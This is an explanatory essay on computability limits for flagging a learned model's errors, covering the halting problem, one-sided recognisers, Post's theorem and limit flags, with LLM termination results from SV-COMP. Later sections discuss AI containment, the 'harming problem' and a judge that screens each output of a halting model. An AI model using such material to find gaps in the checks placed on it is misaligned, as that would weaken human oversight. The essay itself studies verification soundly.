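# Can an algorithm flag the inputs on which a learned approximator is wrong?

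## What a flag for wrong answers has to do

Machine learning produces programs that approximate functions nobody can write down as explicit rules, or that would take too long to compute exactly, such as the diagnosis that fits a scan or the behaviour of a piece of software. Such a program returns an answer on every input, and some of its answers are wrong. A wrong answer does less damage when it comes with a warning, because someone can then check the case by hand. Computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and cannot do, lets us ask whether a second algorithm could supply that warning by taking the same input and reporting whether the first program's answer is correct. The answer depends on the function, the program that approximates it, and what we require of the warning.

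*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. The models had to judge whether each program terminates, meaning that it eventually stops whatever input it receives. They could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". One version of the test took a single answer per program. Another used unanimity as the signal that a user could rely on the answer. It drew ten answers from the same model and kept a verdict only when all the votes for or against termination agreed. Otherwise the result was "unknown".

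*Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) sets out the competition's scoring rules, which penalize mistakes heavily. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a correct "does not terminate" earns 1, if it comes with a checkable proof. "Unknown" earns nothing. A wrong "does not terminate" loses 16 points, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32. The voting rule raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 3,211 to 3,520 and its share of unknowns from 0.5% to 3%. The score of the smaller model Qwen3-32B rose from 225 to 2,895, but its share of unknowns rose from 2% to 23%, and it did worse on a measure that counts every "unknown" as a mistake.

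Unanimity plainly helped. But a unanimous verdict can still be wrong, because all ten votes come from one model and nothing in the procedure stops them from sharing an error. We need some definitions to state what a signal would have to do to rule out a shared error.

### The target, the approximator and where they differ

The *target function* f is the function whose values count as the correct answers. In the termination test, f assigns to each C program the verdict that is in fact true of it. The *approximator* g is a computable function, usually learned from data, that always answers and whose designers want it to agree with f. The inputs then fall into two parts. The *success set* contains the inputs on which g is right, and the *failure set* contains those on which it is wrong:

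S = {x : g(x) = f(x)},  F = {x : g(x) ≠ f(x)}.

When the outputs are real numbers, requiring exact agreement is usually too strict, so we pick a *tolerance* ε > 0 and count g as right on x when |f(x) − g(x)| < ε. The failure set contains every x where the error is ε or more.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) set up the problem this way in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*. They link it to a question from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who had asked whether an autonomous machine can recognise a task it will get wrong and call a person instead. In the formal version, the ability to recognise such a task becomes an algorithm that sorts inputs into S and F.

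Both sets depend on g as well as on f, so they change when the model is retrained, and a flag that worked for the old model may be useless for the new one. A flag only has to locate the errors that g already makes; it doesn't have to improve g.

### Deciding, semi-deciding and the halting problem

An *algorithm* here means a program for an idealised computer with no limit on time or memory. The standard mathematical model of such a computer is the Turing machine. If no algorithm can perform a task, then no real computer can be programmed to perform it, however fast the hardware. But a proof that an algorithm exists does not show that it is practical, since it might take longer than the age of the universe to run.

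A function is *computable* if some algorithm halts on every input and returns the function's value. A set is *decidable* if some algorithm halts on every input and correctly reports whether the input is in the set. A set is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts with "yes" on every member of the set and runs forever on every other input.

The halting problem separates the two notions. The problem is to decide, given a program p and an input x, whether p eventually stops when run on x. (This concerns a single run, whereas the termination test concerned all possible inputs to a program.) No algorithm decides this correctly for every pair, and the proof takes only a few lines.

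Suppose an algorithm D could decide, for every pair of a program and an input, whether the program halts on that input. We can use D to build a new program q, which takes the text of a program p as its input. First q calls D to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If D returns "yes", q goes into an infinite loop. If D returns "no", q stops at once. Suppose q runs on its own text. If it halts, D must have returned "no", which was wrong. If it runs forever, D must have returned "yes", which was also wrong. So any such D fails on at least one pair.

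Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) find in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's paper never discusses halting. It does contain the framework, including programs that take other programs as input, and a proof that a closely related problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable. The argument above appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

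The theorem rules out only the existence of one algorithm that is right about all pairs. For any single pair, the true answer is either "halts" or "does not halt", and one of two trivial programs prints it.

An algorithm can still semi-decide halting by simulating p on x step by step and answering "yes" if p stops. If p runs forever, so does the simulation, and an observer who has waited a year cannot tell whether p will never stop or is just slow.

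The set of pairs where p runs forever on x, by contrast, is not semi-decidable. Suppose some algorithm halted on exactly those pairs. We could run it alongside the simulation, alternating steps. One of the two would eventually stop, and we would then know whether p halts on x. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The same method shows that a set is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are semi-decidable.

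### Three things one might ask of a flag

The most demanding kind of flag is a *two-sided flag*, an algorithm that always halts and correctly reports whether g is right or wrong on the input. A *success recogniser* halts on exactly the inputs where g is right, and a *failure recogniser* halts on exactly the inputs where g is wrong.

| | On inputs where g is right | On inputs where g is wrong |
|---|---|---|
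| Two-sided flag | halts with "right" | halts with "wrong" |
| Success recogniser | halts | runs forever |
| Failure recogniser | runs forever | halts |

The literature mostly uses the term "exit flag", which comes from numerical software such as MATLAB, where a solver returns a code along with its result. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021) defines the exit flag as a function that equals 1 where an algorithm produces the required number of correct digits and 0 where it fails. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) distinguishes a strong exit flag, which must always stop, from a weak one, which stops only on the inputs of interest. These can be either the inputs where the algorithm succeeds or those where it fails.

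Boche and colleagues record that a two-sided flag exists exactly when S is decidable, a success recogniser exactly when S is semi-decidable, and a failure recogniser exactly when F is semi-decidable. These equivalences nearly restate the definitions, but they are useful because they turn a vague question about trust into one that computability theory has tools for.

Two trivial approximators for the halting problem each have one kind of recogniser but not the other, so neither has a two-sided flag. The first answers "halts" on every pair. It is right on exactly the halting pairs, so the simulation already serves as its success recogniser. A failure recogniser would have to halt on exactly the non-halting pairs, and we have just seen that no algorithm does. The second answers "does not halt" on every pair, so it is wrong on exactly the halting pairs. The simulation therefore recognises its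 failures, and no algorithm recognises its successes.

Someone with a success recogniser can wait until it halts and then act knowing the answer is right, but they may wait forever. A failure recogniser eventually raises an alarm for every error, but the absence of an alarm so far doesn't show that the answer is right. After an hour without an alarm, one could still come in the second hour, when the user may have already acted on the answer.

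### Answering, abstaining and running forever

One can also write a program that is able to decline to answer, instead of attaching a flag to one that always answers. On each input, such a program returns an answer, returns "I don't know", or runs forever. Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch (2018), in *Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs*, distinguish errors of omission, where the program gives no answer, from errors of commission, where it gives a wrong one. A *never-wrong algorithm* makes no errors of commission, but it may return "I don't know" or run forever.

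A success recogniser can be turned into a never-wrong algorithm. The algorithm runs the recogniser on x and outputs g(x) only if the recogniser halts. It therefore answers on exactly the success set and runs forever on every other input.

If a program declines to answer by running forever, the user never learns that no answer is coming. A *time limit* fixes this. The program simulates p on x for a million steps, then returns "halts" if p has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. It always finishes and is never wrong, but it misses every pair that halts later. It can also recognise some endless runs. If the simulated machine returns to exactly the same state, including its memory, it will repeat itself forever, so the program can safely return "does not halt". Longer limits and more such tests let the program answer more pairs without introducing errors, but some pairs will always remain unanswered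 because no program can decide the halting problem.

Never being wrong is no achievement by itself, because a program that answers "I don't know" to every input is never wrong. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "trustworthy" for AI that never answers incorrectly, and describes this program as "entirely reliable, but not particularly useful". The program would still do respectably in a software-verification contest, where it would score zero. In the experiment of Sultan and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o, judged on single answers, scored −5,145. One tool in SV-COMP (2026) scored −131,447 in a category where the maximum was 23,331.

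So a claim of reliability means little without the algorithm's *coverage*, the share of inputs on which it gives an answer. For a finite test set, this is a simple fraction. With the voting rule, Qwen3's coverage of the termination programs was 77% and GPT-5's was 97%. For an infinite set of inputs, Astor and colleagues use density, which is the limit of the share among the first n inputs in an ordered list as n grows. For example, the even numbers have density 1/2 among the whole numbers in their usual order. Changing the order can change the density, so a coverage figure for infinitely many inputs depends on which inputs are listed early.

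*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats this kind of abstention as a goal that benchmarks for language models should reward.

### A guarantee for each input, or on average

All the definitions so far concern individual inputs. If a two-sided flag returns "right" on x, then g(x) is correct, for every x without exception. Most claims about deployed systems are weaker. They have the form

P( g(x) ≠ f(x) | the flag returns "right" ) ≤ δ,

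where x comes at random from some distribution and δ is a small number such as 0.01. A confidence score tuned on past examples can at best support a statement of this second kind.

A bound on how often the flag is wrong is much weaker than a guarantee for each input. Suppose an approximator is right on 99% of inputs and its flag always returns "right". The flag is correct 99% of the time, so it meets the bound with δ = 0.01, yet it misses every error. The bound also holds only for the distribution it assumes. If users start to send different inputs, the error rate can rise from 1% to 30% while the flag's output stays the same. A guarantee for each input still holds after such a change because it doesn't depend on how often an input occurs.

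Boche and colleagues set average guarantees aside because the size of the failure set describes the problem as a whole, while a user with one input wants to know about that input. Matthew Colbrook, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, said in a university press release that it is acceptable for an AI system to make mistakes in some situations, "but it needs to be honest about it".

An average guarantee may still be good enough, and the competition's scoring rules determine how likely a verdict must be to be correct before it is worth giving. Suppose a tool assigns probability p to a program terminating. The verdict "terminates" gains 2 points with probability p and loses 32 with probability 1 − p, so it beats "unknown" on average when 2p > 32(1 − p), or p > 16/17 (about 94%). A tool that maximises its expected score will therefore accept some wrong verdicts, despite the large penalty.

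The same competition also requires a tool that answers "does not terminate" to supply a *witness*, a description of an execution that never ends, which a separate program, the validator, checks. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, count 16 such validators for C programs in the latest edition. If the validator is sound, a witness that passes proves that the program does not terminate, whatever the tool's record on other programs. GPT-5 produced a valid witness for only 41.4% of the non-terminating programs that it identified correctly. For the rest, its verdict was right, but a user had only the model's track record as evidence.

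## Flagging every error when inputs are discrete

Every text, program or image file is a finite string of symbols, and we can number all such strings 0, 1, 2 and so on, so an approximator that works on any of them is a function on the whole numbers. This is the easiest setting in which to ask for a two-sided flag, because an algorithm can read each input completely and compare two answers exactly. The simplest targets are yes/no questions, where f(n) is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It is a theorem that if f and g both take only the values 0 and 1, then g has a two-sided flag if and only if f is computable.

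### A perfect flag for a yes/no question is a perfect solver

Suppose first that f is computable. On input n, the flag runs the algorithm for f, runs g, and compares the two results. Both runs halt, so the flag always halts with the correct answer.

Now suppose that g has a two-sided flag. To compute f(n), run g on n and then run the flag. If the flag returns "right", output g(n). If it returns "wrong", output the other value:

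f(n) = g(n) if the flag returns "right",  f(n) = 1 − g(n) if it returns "wrong".

Only two answers are possible, so when g's answer is wrong, the other is correct. This procedure always halts, so f is computable.

For yes/no questions, identifying exactly which of a learned model's answers are wrong is in principle no easier than answering the questions correctly. Given a program that flags those errors, one could answer every question correctly by reversing the model's flagged answers and keeping the rest.

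Whether a yes/no approximator of f has a two-sided flag therefore depends only on f. If one approximator has such a flag, then f is computable, so every other approximator has one too. If f is not computable, none has. For the halting problem, this means that every approximator answering "halts" or "does not halt" lacks a two-sided flag, as the two constant approximators did, whatever its accuracy or training.

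High accuracy does not guarantee that a two-sided flag exists. Suppose we number all programs that need no input. No algorithm decides which of them halt, because we can write any input into the text of the program that uses it. Let f(n) = 1 when n is 2^k for some k ≥ 1 and program k halts, and let f(n) = 0 otherwise. The approximator that always answers 0 makes at most 19 mistakes on the inputs up to a million, and its error rate tends to zero as the range of inputs grows. A two-sided flag for it would still decide the halting problem, because it would flag 2^k exactly when program k halts.

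Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, call a set A coarsely computable if some computable set R differs from it only on a set of density 0. If f and g are the indicator functions of A and R, the failure set is exactly the set of inputs on which A and R differ. So if A is coarsely computable but not computable, g is almost always right but has no two-sided flag.

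If g makes only finitely many mistakes, a flag can catch them all by storing a list of them. In that case f is g with finitely many corrections, so f is computable. Every approximator of a non-computable yes/no target therefore makes infinitely many errors.

### Three possible answers

The flipping step worked because ruling out one of two answers leaves only one. With three possible answers, "wrong" leaves two candidates, and the theorem fails in that direction. Using the same list of programs, let

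f(0) = 2,  f(n) = 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not, for n > 0,

and let g always answer 2. An algorithm for f would decide the halting problem, so f is not computable. But g is right on 0 and wrong everywhere else, and the flag only has to check whether n is 0. It always halts, it never errs, and it brings us no closer to computing f.

A requirement that each answer be plausible for its own input would exclude this g, since 2 is obviously wrong for every n above 0. But the example doesn't depend on g being nearly always wrong. Suppose the halting questions appear only at the inputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and f is 2 everywhere else. Then the constant answer 2 is right on all but a vanishing share of inputs, and its flag checks whether n is one of those powers of two. The same works with less artificial labels. If the task is to sort texts into "not a valid program", "halts" and "does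 not halt", and g always answers "not a valid program", then a syntax checker is a two-sided flag for g.

Part of the theorem still holds. If g has a two-sided flag, its success set, where g equals f, is decidable. We can then define an algorithm h that returns g(n) when the flag returns "right" and "I don't know" when it returns "wrong". This h always halts and never gives a wrong value. Astor and colleagues call such an h a *strong partial description* of f. In the first example h gives a value for only one input, and in the version with powers of two it does so for nearly all of them.

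We can also go back from h to a flag if some value is never correct. Replacing "I don't know" with that value gives an approximator whose errors we can identify exactly. For every n above 0, the value 2 works. A yes/no approximator has no such value, so it has to guess 0 or 1 on the hard inputs. If f is not computable, no algorithm can separate all the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

If f has three possible answers, flags for two different approximators are enough to recover it. A flag for "always 0" identifies the inputs where f is 0, a flag for "always 1" identifies those where f is 1, and on the remaining inputs f must be 2. With k possible answers, k − 1 such flags are enough. So a non-computable target with finitely many possible answers has at least one approximator without a two-sided flag, such as "always 1" in the example above.

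Even this can fail when there are infinitely many possible answers. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes the *busy beaver*, a Turing machine with n states that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many nonblank symbols as any such machine can. Let B(n) be that number of symbols, and let g be any computable function. We can build a machine that writes down n, computes g(n), and leaves g(n) + 1 symbols on the tape. It needs roughly log₂ n states to write n and a fixed number for the rest, so for large n it has fewer than n states. Therefore B(n) > g(n) for all large n, and g can equal B on only finitely many inputs. A flag can store the list of those inputs and mark every other input as an error.

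So every approximator of B has a two-sided flag, although B is not computable. The argument proves that each list exists but doesn't show how to find it. No algorithm can produce a correct flag for every g. If one could, we could compute B(n) by producing the flags for "always 0", "always 1", "always 2" and so on, and running each on n until one returned "right".

### What the general impossibility claim needs

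Boche and colleagues conclude from their results on exit flags that any algorithm for a problem described by a non-computable function answers some inputs incorrectly, and that no algorithm recognises all of these failures. The first claim is true by definition, since an algorithm with no errors would compute the function. But the constant answer 2 shows that the second claim does not hold for all non-computable functions. Boche and colleagues do hedge a little, adding that machines fail to know when they don't know "in certain scenarios".

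The claim holds for every non-computable f, by the same flipping argument, under three conditions. First, the recogniser must raise no false alarms, since otherwise it could catch every error by flagging every input. Second, it must always halt. If g always answers "does not halt", its errors are exactly the halting pairs, and a recogniser that is allowed to run forever can find all of them by simulation. Third, learning that g is wrong must reveal the right answer. It does whenever an algorithm can name two candidates for each input, one of which is correct, and g always picks one of the two, as with yes/no questions.

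The formal result behind the claim assumes instead that the inputs form a connected set of real inputs, such as an interval. The only decidable subsets of such a set are the whole set and the empty set, because computable functions on real numbers are continuous. An approximator with a two-sided flag is therefore within tolerance either everywhere or nowhere. The paper's corollary omits the second case. Suppose f gives the sign of a real number as −1, 0 or 1, the tolerance is 1/2, and g always returns 5. Then g is always wrong, and a flag that always returns "wrong" is always correct. The claim becomes correct if we also assume that g is right on at least one input and that no computable function stays within tolerance of f everywhere.

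### Rice's theorem and questions about all programs

Discussions of whether anyone can verify an AI system often cite a different impossibility result, *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of the function that a program computes. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces the theorem with the example that no algorithm can decide whether a given program computes the successor function, n + 1.

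The proof turns any such decider into a solver for the halting problem. Given a program p and an input x, write a new program q that takes a number n, first runs p on x, and then returns n + 1. If p halts on x, then q computes the successor function. If p runs forever, q never returns anything. A decider for "computes the successor function", applied to q, would thus reveal whether p halts on x. For another property, replace the last step of q by a program that has the property. (This assumes that a program which never returns anything lacks the property. If it has the property, run the argument on the opposite property.)

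Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses two limits of Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every program, but the question may still be settled for a particular program. It also applies only to what a program computes, not to how the program computes it. For instance, it is easy to decide whether a Turing machine has exactly n states. Fox argues that the theorem therefore cannot settle in general whether an algorithm could detect traits such as being moral or contained, since some traits may depend on a machine's running time or memory use.

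In the flag problem, f and g are fixed and the flag receives an input, whereas in Rice's theorem the algorithm receives a program and has to judge its behaviour on all inputs. Either problem can be solvable when the other is not. Let the correct answer always be 0, and for each pair p, x let g(n) be 1 if p halts on x within n steps and 0 otherwise. Every such g always halts, and its flag only has to check whether g(n) is 0. But g is right on every input only if p never halts on x, so no algorithm can decide which of these approximators are always right. The reverse holds for the halting problem, where we know without any computation that every approximator errs somewhere, but no yes/no approximator has a two-sided flag.

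Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, moves between the two kinds of question. He asks whether an algorithm can verify a fixed AI system, but his formal verifier has to handle arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem rules out only that kind of verifier. For one fixed system and one fixed property, as for a single halting question, some trivial program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is.

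The *harming problem* of Alfonseca and colleagues is closer to flagging inputs. The problem is to decide whether running a program R on an input D will harm humans. In their proof, R simulates a Turing machine T on an input I and then performs a harmful action, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. They state the result for arbitrary programs, but this R is fixed and only its input varies, so even for this one program, no algorithm can identify all the harmful inputs. The difficulty arises because R can run forever. An approximator always answers, so we can run it in isolation and look at the answer before anyone acts on it.

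Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, build a safeguard on this observation. They assume a judge, a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But if a model always halts, we can run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one it approves. Gumbau Mezquita objects that considering only finite, halting systems gives certainty about one system at a time, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. This objection is valid against a universal certificate, but not against a check on each output.

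Computer scientists have also used this kind of check on ordinary software. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes the *program checker* of Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, which runs after a program has processed an input and either certifies the output or declares the program buggy. "Buggy" may mean that the program errs on some other input, so the checker is not quite a two-sided flag.

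The weak point of the safeguard is the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. If a computable judge approved an answer exactly when it was correct, we could compute f(n) by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on until the judge approved a number, however many answers were possible. Such a judge therefore exists only when f is computable. A flag has to assess only one answer per input, g(n), so a computable flag can exist for some functions f that have no computable judge.

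## Flags that halt on one side only

When a yes/no target is not computable, none of its approximators has a two-sided flag, but some have a one-sided flag. This flag halts on exactly the inputs in the success set or exactly those in the failure set, whichever is semi-decidable. Two approximators of the same function can therefore have different recognisers, and some approximators have neither kind.

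### The inputs that a never-wrong algorithm answers

If a success set is semi-decidable, an algorithm that returns g(x) only after the success recogniser accepts x is never wrong and answers exactly the inputs in that set. Conversely, the set of inputs that a never-wrong algorithm answers is always semi-decidable. Let h be a never-wrong algorithm for f, and let A be the set of inputs it answers. A program can semi-decide A by running h on x, halting with "yes" if h returns an answer, and looping forever if h returns "I don't know". If h runs forever, so does the program, so it halts on exactly the members of A.

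This argument doesn't use the fact that h is never wrong, but we need that fact to check an approximator g against h. On every input in A, h(x) equals f(x), so we can learn whether g is right by comparing g(x) with h(x). So h acts as a two-sided flag on A for every approximator of f, including any retrained version of g.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* lists an equivalent definition of semi-decidability that uses certificates. A set is semi-decidable exactly when there is an always-halting checker R such that x is in the set if and only if R accepts the pair (x, y) for some y, which serves as a certificate that x belongs. Given a recogniser, we can take y to be the number of steps it runs on x before halting, which R can check by running it for that long. Given a checker, a recogniser can try every possible y in turn until R accepts. So g has a success recogniser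 exactly when some always-halting checker accepts a certificate for every input on which g is correct and for no input on which g is wrong.

Some never-wrong algorithms do not arise from an approximator with a success recogniser, because requiring an answer on every input can cause errors on inputs that the algorithm answers correctly. For example, number all programs that take a number as input, and let h(n) run program n on input n. If the output is 0, h returns 1. If the output is 1, h returns 0. In all other cases h runs forever. Let f(n) equal h(n) where h answers and 0 elsewhere, so that h is never wrong about f. Any yes/no approximator g is some program e in the list, so h(e) = 1 − g(e). Therefore g is wrong on e, although h answers e correctly.

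A recogniser can also be used to list the members of its set. In round k, the listing algorithm runs the recogniser for k steps on each of the first k inputs and prints every input on which it halts. Every member of the set eventually appears, and nothing else does. The logician Emil Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, works with sets that an algorithm can list in this way. For a success recogniser, printing g(x) next to each x turns the list into a growing table of certified answers.

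The entries appear in no useful order, so we can't conclude anything from the fact that an input x hasn't appeared yet. Post cites a result of Stephen Kleene that an infinite set is decidable exactly when some algorithm lists it in increasing order without repetitions. With such a list, we could stop looking for x as soon as the entries passed it.

Post uses this to show that every infinite semi-decidable set contains an infinite decidable one. He goes through the list and keeps only entries larger than all those already kept. If g has a success recogniser and infinitely many successes, we can build an algorithm that always halts, answers correctly on infinitely many inputs, never answers wrongly, and outputs "I don't know" on the rest. A time limit on the recogniser also guarantees halting, but it loses the certificates that take longer than the limit.

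### Three approximators of the halting function

Suppose the programs that need no input are numbered, and let H be the set of numbers n for which program n halts. The target f(n) is 1 if n is in H and 0 otherwise. As with pairs of a program and an input, simulation recognises the members of H, but no algorithm recognises the non-members. The approximator "never halts", which outputs 0 for every n, is wrong exactly on H, so it has only a failure recogniser. The approximator "always halts", which outputs 1 for every n, is correct exactly on H, so it has only a success recogniser.

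For an approximator with neither, we ask about each program twice. Let the inputs 2n − 1 and 2n both stand for the question whether program n halts, so that f(2n − 1) = f(2n). The *split approximator* answers "does not halt" on every odd input and "halts" on every even one. Its success and failure sets are

S = {2n − 1 : n ∉ H} ∪ {2n : n ∈ H},

F = {2n − 1 : n ∈ H} ∪ {2n : n ∉ H}.

If the approximator had a success recogniser, running that recogniser on 2n − 1 would halt exactly when program n never halts. Running a failure recogniser on 2n would do the same. No algorithm can do this for every n, so neither recogniser exists.

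| Approximator | Success set | Failure set | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never halts" | programs that run forever | programs that halt | failure only |
| "Always halts" | programs that halt | programs that run forever | success only |
| Split | even copies of halting programs, odd copies of the rest | odd copies of halting programs, even copies of the rest | neither |

The split approximator gives two contradictory answers about every program. Exactly one of them is wrong, but no algorithm can tell in every case which one.

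The double coding makes the proof short, but the same result holds for ordinary program texts. Suppose an approximator answers "halts" when the text has an even number of characters and "does not halt" otherwise. Adding a space at the end changes the answer without changing what the program does. So every program has one version that gets "halts" and another that gets "does not halt", and the same proof works.

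Let g be an approximator of the halting function. Simulating a program can confirm a correct "halts" answer from g and refute a wrong "does not halt" answer. Simulation cannot recognise correct "does not halt" answers or wrong "halts" answers. A success recogniser therefore exists exactly when the correct "does not halt" answers form a semi-decidable set, and a failure recogniser exists exactly when the wrong "halts" answers do.

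What an approximator guesses in doubtful cases can determine which recogniser exists. For example, an approximator might simulate each program for a million steps. If it answers "halts" only when the program has stopped, and "does not halt" otherwise, its "halts" answers are never wrong, so it has a failure recogniser. If it instead answers "does not halt" only when the program has returned to an earlier state, and "halts" otherwise, its "does not halt" answers are all correct and easy to identify, so it has a success recogniser.

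For some targets, even the constant approximators have neither recogniser. The termination test for language models asked whether a program stops on every input it might receive. The approximator "always terminates" is right on exactly the programs that do. If we ignore limits on memory, neither these programs nor the others form a semi-decidable set. To see this, start with a program p that needs no input and build two new programs:

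- The program q₁ ignores its input and runs p. It stops on every input exactly when p halts.
- The program q₂ takes a number n and simulates p for n steps. If p is still running, q₂ stops, and if p has halted, q₂ goes into an infinite loop. It stops on every input exactly when p never halts.

A recogniser for programs that fail to halt on some input would halt on q₁ exactly when p never halts. A recogniser for programs that halt on every input would halt on q₂ under the same condition. Neither recogniser can exist, because no algorithm halts on exactly those programs p that never halt.

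This also limits the witnesses that the software-verification competition requires for the verdict "does not terminate". If every non-terminating program had a witness that a sound, always-halting validator accepted, we could recognise all these programs by trying every possible witness. No procedure can do that for programs with unlimited memory, so some of them have no acceptable witness, whatever format the organisers choose.

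### Post's theorem

None of these approximators has both recognisers. This follows from a theorem in Post's paper that a set is decidable if and only if both it and its complement are semi-decidable.

The easy direction starts with an algorithm that decides a set. Replacing its "no" with an infinite loop gives a recogniser for the set. Replacing its "yes" with an infinite loop instead gives a recogniser for the complement, which halts when the answer is "no".

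For the other direction, an algorithm can decide whether x is in the set by running the recognisers for the set and its complement on x in alternating steps, as in the proof that no algorithm recognises the programs that run forever. Exactly one recogniser halts, and which one halts determines the answer. Post's own proof uses lists instead of recognisers, taking entries alternately from a list of the set and a list of its complement until one equals x.

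An approximator's success set and failure set are complements, so if it has recognisers for both, running them in parallel gives a two-sided flag. Such a flag is impossible when the target is a non-computable yes/no function. Therefore, *every approximator of a non-computable yes/no target has at most one of the two recognisers*. This can fail when there are three possible answers. The earlier approximator that always answers 2 has a two-sided flag, and hence both recognisers, although its target is not computable.

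Boche and Pohl use parallel runs to rule out both one-sided flags in a problem from numerical simulation. Their flags concern whether any algorithm can compute the required value, rather than whether a particular approximator is right. The input is a program that computes a smooth periodic function u to any desired precision, and the task is to find the slope of u at 0. For some of these functions the slope is not a computable number, meaning no algorithm approximates it to every desired precision. A preliminary test that halts on exactly the functions whose slope is computable would help, as would one that halts on exactly the others.

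To rule out the first test, Boche and Pohl take a function u whose slope at 0 is not computable and multiply it by a computable number λ between 0 and 1. The slope of λu at 0 is computable exactly when λ = 0. They run the supposed test on λu in parallel with a program that calculates λ more and more precisely and halts once it can exclude 0. Exactly one of the two halts, and which one it is shows whether λ is 0.

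No algorithm can decide this for every λ. Given any program, let λ be 2^(−t) if the program halts at step t, and 0 if it never halts. We can calculate this λ to any precision by running the program long enough, but deciding whether it is 0 would solve the halting problem.

The failure of one test doesn't imply the failure of the other, so the second needs its own proof. Boche and Pohl give one by smoothing u by an adjustable amount. The slope at 0 is computable for every positive amount of smoothing, but not when the amount is 0. A test that halted only on non-computable slopes would again decide whether a number is 0.

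### Certifying answers and recalling them

Maintainers could use a success recogniser to build a published table of g's answers. The table would start empty and grow, and readers could be certain of each entry as soon as it appeared. With a failure recogniser, the maintainers would instead start with all of g's answers and remove entries as the recogniser flagged them. They would eventually remove every wrong entry and never a correct one, but at any given time, a reader could not tell from an entry's presence whether it was correct.

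The second table is useful when people can undo an action based on a wrong answer. A program that recommends which files to archive could use it if someone can restore the files later. If the files will be permanently deleted, only a certificate that arrives before the deletion helps.

If f is a non-computable yes/no target, no computable function bounds the wait for an alarm. Suppose a computable function b did, so that any alarm on input x came within b(x) steps. The absence of an alarm by then would certify g(x), giving us a two-sided flag, which is impossible for such an f. Every computable b is too small for infinitely many errors, since we could store a finite number of exceptions in a table and correct b. For example, waiting 2^(2^n) steps on input n misses infinitely many errors. The same argument applies to a success recogniser, whose certificates can arrive later than any computable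 deadline.

For yes/no questions, when a failure recogniser flags x, we know that g(x) is wrong and therefore that 1 − g(x) is right. The failure recogniser for g is thus also the success recogniser for the approximator that always gives the opposite answer to g. For example, the simulation that recognises the failures of "never halts" also recognises the successes of "always halts". A failure recogniser therefore gives certainty about the right answer only for inputs on which g is wrong. With three or more possible answers, it may not give even that, because knowing that g(x) is wrong can leave several answers possible.

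### Verdicts that may change

With a failure recogniser for a yes/no approximator, we can output g(x) at once and switch to the opposite answer if the recogniser halts. With a success recogniser, we can output the opposite of g(x) first and switch to g(x) if the recogniser halts. Both procedures reach the right answer on every input after at most one change, even though f is not computable. However, neither procedure signals when its current answer is final.

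Two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* study procedures of this kind. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considers algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem *in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, imagines a machine that prints "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times. If we always trust the latest answer, we make only finitely many mistakes, but Putnam writes that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

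We can weaken the two-sided flag in the same way. A *limit flag* labels g(x) "right" or "wrong" at each stage t = 1, 2, 3, … It may change the label finitely many times, and the final label must be correct. The split approximator has a limit flag, although it has neither recogniser. On an even input, where the approximator answers "halts", the flag starts with "wrong" and switches to "right" if a simulation of the program halts. On an odd input, it starts with "right" and switches to "wrong" if the simulation halts.

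A yes/no approximator g has a limit flag if and only if its target f is solvable in the limit. To solve f in the limit using a limit flag, we guess g(x) while the flag's verdict is "right" and 1 − g(x) while it is "wrong". To build a limit flag from a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on f(x), we compare each guess with g(x) and output "right" if they match and "wrong" if they don't. So, as with two-sided flags, whether a limit flag exists depends only on the target.

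Putnam shows that the yes/no questions solvable in the limit are exactly those an algorithm could decide with the help of an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

Suppose first that a sequence of guesses eventually settles. For each stage t, we write a program that searches for a change of guess after t and halts if it finds one. We ask the oracle whether this program halts for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the answer is no. The guess at that stage is final, so we return it.

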